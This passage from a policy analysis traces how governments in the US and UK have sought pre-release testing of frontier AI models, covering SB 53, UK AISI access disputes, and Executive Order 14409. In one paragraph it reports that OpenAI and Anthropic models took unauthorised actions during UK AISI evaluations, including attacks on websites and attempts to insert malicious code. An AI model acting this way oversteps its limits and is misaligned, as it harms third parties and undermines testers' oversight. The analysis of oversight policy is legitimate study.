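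The associations objected mostly to details of the bill. They thought a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They considered quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign spies might obtain them. They also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine, which they said could reach $1 million for a paperwork error. In the objections that the committee printed, they did not ask for federal testing to replace the state's duties.

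The point about small companies is good, but it also counts against the pathway, because a small developer with a dangerous model does not have to sign anything with CAISI. The legislature answered the broader case for voluntary action in SB 53. It found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers" reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

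### The best case for OpenAI's pathway

OpenAI could have made a better case than the one in Lehane's letter. SB 53 gives the state many documents but does not require outside testing of unreleased models. That summer, CAISI's staff found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that a published framework would not have revealed. If California had to choose between documents and tests, the tests might well protect its residents more.

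A state also has few ways to get a private company to accept federal testing. By August 2025, NIST had announced agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. An exemption from state law might have persuaded others to sign, and California would not have had to pay for staff or laboratories. Lehane hinted at this when he wrote that states should "incentivize" developers to work with federal agencies.

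SB 53 by then required too little for an exemption from it to be worth much. According to Anthropic, the large developers already did most of what it required, and the maximum fine was small for companies of their size. A developer that did not want officials to examine its unreleased model would be unlikely to agree to it just to avoid publishing a framework. A stricter law such as SB 1047 would have made the exemption far more attractive, but the public would have lost far more protection whenever a company signed an agreement and did little under it. The exemption would also not have led to new tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because both companies had signed agreements a year earlier.

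California could have avoided these problems by giving credit only for duties that the federal agreement covered, and only for models that a developer had submitted. Under SB 53 as enacted, that credit would have excused developers from almost nothing, because the agreement covers testing and the law doesn't require any. A pathway through CAISI would make much more sense alongside a state law that required outside testing. A developer could then satisfy the state by showing that federal experts had tested its model, and California would not need to hire its own testers.

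OpenAI could have asked for such a law, or a federal one. If CAISI's tests protect the public better than anything a state can do, it is odd to let a competitor avoid them by not signing an agreement. Lehane did not address that possibility in his letter, and in his March submission he had insisted that taking part remain optional.

### A compulsory federal alternative

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill for AI evaluation at the Department of Energy. It would have assigned testing to a federal body with national security expertise, as Lehane recommended, but made it mandatory for developers above the threshold.

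The bill's programme would cover more than the dangers CAISI concentrates on. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) lists national security, civil liberties and labour protections among its concerns. The department's knowledge of nuclear weapons would not help it judge a model's effect on workers.

Accounts of the bill differ on what a developer would have to do before release. Hawley's office said developers would have to submit information about their products to the department. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a developer could not deploy a model commercially until the model met the bill's safety criteria. If Nextgov is right, the bill would create a licensing regime.

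According to LegisLetter, the department would have only 90 days after the bill became law to set up the programme. That might be enough time to start collecting information and arranging access to models, but it would be very little time to write a standard that a model must pass.

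## Britain, 2023 to 2026: early access while a promised law waits

Britain's Labour Party came to power in 2024 after promising a law to bind the few companies that build frontier models. Two years later it had not introduced one, and UK AISI could still test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Developers had first promised such access to the previous government, led by the Conservative Rishi Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety.

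### What developers agreed to at Bletchley

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. It was unclear what the companies would share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

On 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak closed the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Until then, he said, only the companies themselves had tested new models, and "that must change".

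The official text is weaker than the speech. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies and eleven governments (counting the European Union as one) "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and governments "plan" to build the capacity to run them. The text does not oblige companies to hand over models or specify how long testers would have or what kind of access they would get. UKTN (2023) reported on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, but nothing in the text would have let a government enforce it.

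Before the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give the British institute pre-release access to their latest advanced models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The commitment was voluntary but, unlike the summit text, it specified who would get access and when.

The text also divided responsibility between countries. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries", and would share results, where they safely could, with the countries where a model would be deployed. Most of the companies at Bletchley were American, so on a literal reading the United States would oversee the testing of most frontier models and Britain would rely on what it shared, though the text preserved every government's right to protect its own citizens. Sunak was counting on more than shared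 results, and thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had.

The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quoted two chief executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see the institute launched, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that managing AI's risks depended critically on governments being able to measure what models could do. Neither said whether the law should require companies to take part. The release also quoted Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who was more doubtful and said voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

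Late in 2023, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that the government planned no AI bill in that session of Parliament, according to the UK Parliament's transcript.

### Reports that developers had withheld their models

Within months, the press was reporting doubts about the promised access. According to China Daily, in February 2024 the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, responded to a critical Financial Times article by writing that companies had agreed to government tests before release and that his institute was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said of developers that, where testers found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", but the government had no power to require this.

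Politico then reported in April that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the institute before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the report in its newsletter and wrote that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have fallen through. The report was embarrassing for OpenAI and Anthropic because both had promised pre-release access. Meta was not among the four companies that the Ada Lovelace Institute listed, so it may not have broken any commitment more specific than the summit's general text.

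The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed the reports in May. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had changed anything as a result and whether any had refused to make a change. It also asked the government to list the models the institute had failed to obtain and name any developer that had refused access.

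A legislator would need facts much like these to decide whether voluntary testing was enough, but the government has since declined to publish some of them. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

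Access improved during 2024. The institute's first published results came from models that were already public, which it had tested in April, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. After a second summit, in Seoul in May, a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* confirmed that the institute had carried out its first pre-deployment tests. By the end of the year it had tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its American counterpart. The gaps in early 2024 may therefore have arisen partly because the institute was new. It had only just over 30 technical staff by the time of the Seoul summit.

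### Labour's promised bill

In February 2024, before losing office, the Conservative government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems and conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced capabilities, Computer Weekly reported.

Labour went further and pledged legislation in its 2024 manifesto. Ministers repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament, and at London Tech Week in June 2025. By September 2025 they had not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. That month Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary. Kyle had told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI systems would be catastrophic.

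Labour described two measures, only one of which would have bound developers. The other, described in a government reply to MPs, was legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing. Its purpose, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, was to strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". Like the Senate bill OpenAI supported in 2024, this law would have left developers free to refuse testing.

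The other measure, binding rules for developers, would probably have been narrow. In published evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, a witness said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness objected that such a bill would do little about systems people already used, such as ChatGPT. But that scope is easier to defend for a testing law, because testing before release matters most for models that are not yet out.

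City AM attributed the delay to a tension between the government's wish to promote Britain as a centre of innovation and the difficult politics of regulation. Postponing the law also caused problems for businesses, which knew that rules might be coming but had no text to prepare for.

Voters seemed keener than ministers on binding rules. YouGov polling cited by City AM found that 90 percent wanted developers of frontier models to get approval before training them, and about three-quarters wanted the institute to have statutory powers. Such polls measure support in principle and are a poor guide to how people would choose if a licensing rule kept a useful product out of Britain for six months.

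### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without accompanying details of its safety testing. The company had committed in 2023 to give UK AISI pre-release access. At the Seoul summit in 2024, it and 15 other companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*.

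On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner in the House of Lords. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to clarify its commitment.

The letter was mainly about publication, but Time magazine also reported on the institute's access to the model. Google DeepMind did not give UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment, according to the extracts from Time in *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. A spokesperson, who had not answered an earlier question on the subject, told Time that the company did share the model with the institute. Both statements are true if the institute received the model after the public did.

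Google's reply is therefore a weak defence. Testing after release has some value, as CAISI's attacks on ChatGPT Agent later that year showed, but Google had promised access before release. Google did slightly better on publication, because it produced a safety report, but the report was late. People who rely on such reports to decide whether to use a model need them when the model comes out.

Google received some bad publicity but no penalty. Britain had no equivalent of California's SB 53, enacted a month after the letter, which lets the state seek a fine for a late report. With a law requiring access, it also would not have taken a journalist to discover, five months after the release, that the testers had not received the model in time.

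The parliamentary question of January 2026 presupposed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release. A defender of the voluntary system could argue that embarrassment led Google to comply again, which would be a kind of enforcement. But Google may equally have had its own reasons, and public pressure works only when somebody finds out about a lapse. Google DeepMind was the one company Politico had credited with sharing its models in 2024, so a developer's good record in one year did not guarantee the same in the next.

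### Ministers' case for voluntary testing

In Britain, ministers themselves have cited testing agreements when legislators raised binding rules, whereas in the United States it was mainly OpenAI that did so. In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the government to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect risks to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute already tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 since 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He did not provide the assessment or say how many of those tests came before release.

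Narayan gave a fuller defence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. Narayan named the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions, and said that most other regulation checks compliance after release. She then compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale.

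He thought AI was more like the internet, a general-purpose technology that existing regulators could oversee one use at a time. Britain, he said, had added an institute that could assess models before release and help developers reduce the risks. He called the combination "an appropriate starting position".

The comparison with the internet works well for a model that sorts job applications, because an equality regulator can investigate a biased result and order a remedy. But it works badly for a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, because intervening afterwards would be too late. For dangers of that kind, Narayan's argument depends almost entirely on the institute, which cannot require a company to show it anything.

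In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it seemed a better way to keep people safe. ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* quoted him as saying he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported his claim that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

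Keeping a law in reserve is reasonable, provided people can tell when the voluntary arrangements have failed. In 2024 the Commons committee asked the government to set out the criteria that would trigger legislation and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether they had been met. Narayan's condition in 2026 was far looser. Because the government won't disclose which models its testers received, Parliament cannot judge for itself whether access is getting better or worse.

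Developers' remarks about Britain have mostly concerned which country should lead. In July 2026 Hassabis called for a global framework for testing frontier models, led by the United States. In October Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the BBC that Britain was the best nation to lead on global regulation. Both men were open to going beyond company promises, but an international framework could take years to negotiate. Neither remark amounts to support for a British testing duty in the meantime.

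### What the institute found in 2026

By 2026 the institute had enough money to use whatever access it got. The government allotted it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget was about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. That annual budget was several times CAISI's. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the institute also had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

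In April the institute published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test was a simulated attack on a network that required 32 steps in sequence. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A long chain is much harder than the single challenges in the 2024 tests, because one mistake can spoil all the earlier work. If every step were equally difficult and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need about a 96 percent chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten. Real attacks allow more failures, since an attacker can often retry a step. With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The most important finding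 was that a model could finish at all, which a single success was enough to establish.

Kendall said the evaluation had made other governments "extremely interested" in working with the institute. She announced that in July Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models, and that it would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada.

The institute also studied what it calls cheating, where a model pursues something outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. In August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. It suggested that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This work is good evidence for having a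 government tester, because a developer has less reason than a public body to publicise such findings about its own product, but it doesn't address whether developers should be free to refuse testing.

The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. By then, the institute had lost early access to a new Anthropic model.

### The White House asks developers to wait

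Britain had already seen in June that the US government could cut off British access to American AI models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak. The British government asked for an exemption, but the Trump administration refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

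Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without giving it to UK AISI first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, explained in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. That claim is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 report.

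Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

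The American reason has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them, and a government might well want to fix its own first. If the American review were quick, Britain would lose a week or two. But many companies release a model as soon as they think it is ready, so a tester that has to wait its turn may receive it on the same day as everyone else.

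De Zoete argued that his institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a reasonable way to track what AI can do, since tests of GPT-6 Astra would show much of what tests of Mythos 5.1 would. But it works poorly for finding faults in a particular model's safeguards, because two companies' filters can fail in quite different ways.

The short interruption ended on 12 October, when Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release, following talks with the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any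 outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The known cases show how uneven early access has been:

| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, early 2024 | No | Politico's reporting |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Yes | Joint reports with the US institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No | Time's reporting |
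| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Yes | Google's own launch announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | The director's letter to MPs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No | Press reports and the director's letter |

These are only the cases that became public, so they can't show how often developers withheld a model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did less than it had promised, and Politico's report suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had done the same a year earlier. Mythos 5.1 is different because Anthropic's choice fitted a policy that the US official said applied to "every new frontier model".

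### Would a British law have kept the access?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented American company, is about to release its frontier model Tern worldwide when the White House asks it to keep the model from foreign testers. Under a voluntary agreement, Larkfield can comply and still sell Tern in Britain on the planned day. If Parliament had required developers to give UK AISI any frontier model 30 days before offering it in Britain, complying would force Larkfield to postpone the British launch until the White House withdrew its request and the institute had had the model for 30 days.

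British customers would then wait for Tern, but nobody would sell them an untested model. Larkfield would also have a commercial reason to ask the White House to hurry, which a voluntary agreement does not give it. This may be the best argument for a law in a country that imports most of its frontier models.

The same law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because it tied the duty to the British market and Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. A criminal who stole such a model could still use it against a British hospital, but Parliament has no practical way to make a company in San Francisco provide a model it isn't selling in Britain. Even with a testing law, Britain's access to models like this depends on goodwill and diplomacy.

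Developers might also respond to a testing duty by releasing their models late in Britain or not at all, since it is a smaller market than the United States or the European Union. Washington might treat the duty as a burden on American companies. Ministers who value the institute's unusual access have some reason to fear that compulsion would damage the relationships it depends on. But that argument is weaker since September, when Britain lost access without having imposed a duty on anyone.

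### Parliament's demands and the government's answer

On 14 September, while the institute still did not have Mythos 5.1, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily, that the institute "has no statutory power", and that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they think is too dangerous.

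The committee wanted a single independent regulator, heavier duties for riskier systems, and prior approval for some of the riskiest. The regulator would be able to test systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. This goes much further than a duty to give testers access, and for some systems it would amount to licensing.

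It also grew out of different worries. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions about them, which are mostly problems of how organisations use AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* records that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, had told the committee that the privacy difficulties were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam and colleagues, lawyers at Brabners, doubted that one regulator could know enough about every sector from healthcare to legal services. They also pointed out that developers keep updating a system after its release, so a single approval soon goes out of date.

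These objections are much weaker against a narrow law that would require the few frontier developers to let UK AISI test their models. The institute already has the specialists and already tests models before and after release. A government that found the committee's bill too ambitious could have adopted only this part.

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that could cause serious damage to national security because it can subvert or displace the human authorities responsible. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to progress without government support, and noted that the promised AI bill had still not moved under the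 new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said ministers would use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computer systems, where two pilots had already identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. He also said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and that ministers would look at amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations reported serious AI incidents and near misses.

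Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty, if introduced, might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an incident. In that case, a hospital attacked by an AI system would have to tell the government, but the system's developer would not.

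The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November. In his speech Narayan had told the developers directly that they should not release the system if they could not adequately control the risks. He had no legal power to stop a company that disagreed with him about the risks.

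## January to June 2026: five developers sign and an executive order rules out licensing

In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export-control law against Anthropic, which responded by switching off its two most powerful models for every customer. CAISI's testing agreements gave the government no power to stop a company from offering its models. Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had considered compulsory review of new models, signed testing agreements with three more developers and issued an executive order that ruled out a licensing scheme.

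### Mythos and the talk of compulsory review

The administration was still avoiding regulation in March. That month the White House published a national AI framework that ruled out a new federal agency to regulate AI, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian news report.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the company limited the release because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that the model had identified thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities,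 flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed, in major operating systems and web browsers. Early access to such a model would let officials fix the government's own software before attackers had the same tool.

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering government oversight of models before their release. A White House official dismissed talk of an executive order as speculation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed that the White House was studying an executive order. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released after they had been "proven safe, just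 like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, so taken literally, Hassett's plan would have meant licensing AI models.

Some of his colleagues wanted much less, favouring giving the government first access to new models without any power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, Tom's Hardware reported, but the final order did not.

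Mythos probably sped up a debate that was already under way. The White House's cyber office had also been discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI for use by federal, state and local government. A source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on the framework began before Mythos came out.

### Three new agreements and two revised ones

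NIST announced on 5 May that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the AI Action Plan and the duties Lutnick had given it. Five developers, not including Meta, had now agreed to let the government test models before release, up from two in August 2024.

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from the announcement. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that each company decides what to do about a finding. The agreements are also meant to help officials compare American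 AI with other countries'.

Officials did not say which models CAISI had tested in its more than 40 evaluations, or what the negotiators had changed, according to Jurnalul. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before release. NIST also did not announce a minimum testing period, a definition of the models covered or the conditions for leaving the agreements. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic promised more or less in the new versions than in 2024.

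By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website and did not immediately explain why, Rozen reported for Reuters. The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the executive order. There is no sign that the agreements lapsed, and NIST's website carries the text of the announcement.

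CAISI had also changed directors just before the agreements came out. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House asked him to resign within days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. In The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department said Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when it decided to move in a different direction.

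His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

The Post's account doesn't suggest that officials had in mind a general rule against letting a developer's former employee lead the body that tests its models. There is a reasonable argument for such a rule, but it would hurt CAISI, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them.

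### The order Trump postponed

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. Under the draft, the government would ask developers to give it their models for 90 days before public release, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and codebreaking agency, could evaluate them in secret. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that the government now felt ready to examine models by itself.

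Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that it "could have been a blocker", and that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to the Washington Post, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, had each spoken to him since the previous evening. In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) pointed out that the draft left compliance voluntary for the companies that build AI and already contained a clause against licensing. The draft's only mandatory provision required the Attorney General to enforce the law against people who use AI to break into computers.

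Görgen is right that the draft could not have blocked anything by itself. Trump's worry makes more sense if developers would have felt obliged to take part, because 90 days is long enough for a rival to release a better model. Many companies wanted a shorter review for this reason, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, shortened the review from 90 days to 30.

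### What Executive Order 14409 says

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Testing comes under Section 3, which concerns models with advanced hacking abilities.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring those abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The order gives NIST a consulting role in the work as a whole but does not mention CAISI.

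Within the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

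The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although several news reports described them as coming before public release. Counting from the partner release is better for the testers, because Anthropic had shown with Mythos Preview that a developer may share a powerful model with selected organisations long before releasing it to the public.

But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the order's terms. That would be too short for the expert probing that UK AISI thought could take several weeks. The order also does not specify whether the government should receive a helpful-only model. It leaves such details to the framework, which the agencies finalised in August and the White House had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

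Defining covered frontier models only by their hacking ability leaves a bigger gap. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements if the developer agreed.

| Question | CAISI's agreements, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer submit its model? | No | No |
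| Which models, and at what stage? | No public definition; before and after release | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability; before release to trusted partners |
| How much time and access? | No public minimum; often with reduced safeguards | Up to 30 days; depth of access left to the framework |
| Who sees the results? | CAISI, with experts from other agencies taking part | The agencies, which share assessments with developers "as appropriate" |
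| Can anyone delay the release? | No announced power | No power under Section 3 |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Terms unpublished | A developer can decline to take part; a president can revoke the order |

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance would mean getting the government's consent before a release, so the clause rejects what Hassett had described four weeks earlier.

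The clause prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. It doesn't cancel officials' powers under other laws or prevent Congress from creating such a scheme. In Section 5, Trump expressly preserved each department's legal authority, including that of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls.

### What the companies said

The largest developers praised the order. Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Kent Walker of Google called it "an important step forward", according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). Anthropic said it looked forward to helping the White House put the order into effect. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also welcomed it.

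Companies unsurprisingly liked the order, since they had helped to shape it and did not have to follow it. OpenAI also wanted stricter rules, and on the day of the signing it published a paper, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", calling for a binding national framework in which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, testing would be mandatory, and the framework would include independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

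In March 2025 OpenAI had insisted that federal testing remain optional. The Decoder suggested that the company had commercial as well as safety motives for its change of position, because compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Even if that is right, the change makes it harder for others to argue that mandatory testing would be intolerable for a leading developer.

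### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after the signing, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies.

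Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had assigned a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI had defended CAISI to the administration. Companies had reason to prefer a civilian tester they already knew, and analysts told the Journal that developers might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release.

The Journal relied on anonymous sources, but later reporting supports its account. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. By then the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report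 informally to a White House office.

Some secrecy is justified. A report explaining how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and the 2024 reports on Claude and o1 left out UK AISI's biology findings. But those reports still gave scores and described the tests. CAISI could have kept publishing that much detail without explaining how to carry out an attack.

The halt also weakened the case for voluntary testing as a substitute for law. Before June, a sceptical legislator could read CAISI's published evaluations and judge its work. Afterwards, evidence that the testing protected anyone could come only from the companies or officials, and neither had to publish anything. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reported that Cairncross lost his job on 19 November, but his departure did not give CAISI the right to resume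 publishing.

### The export-control letter

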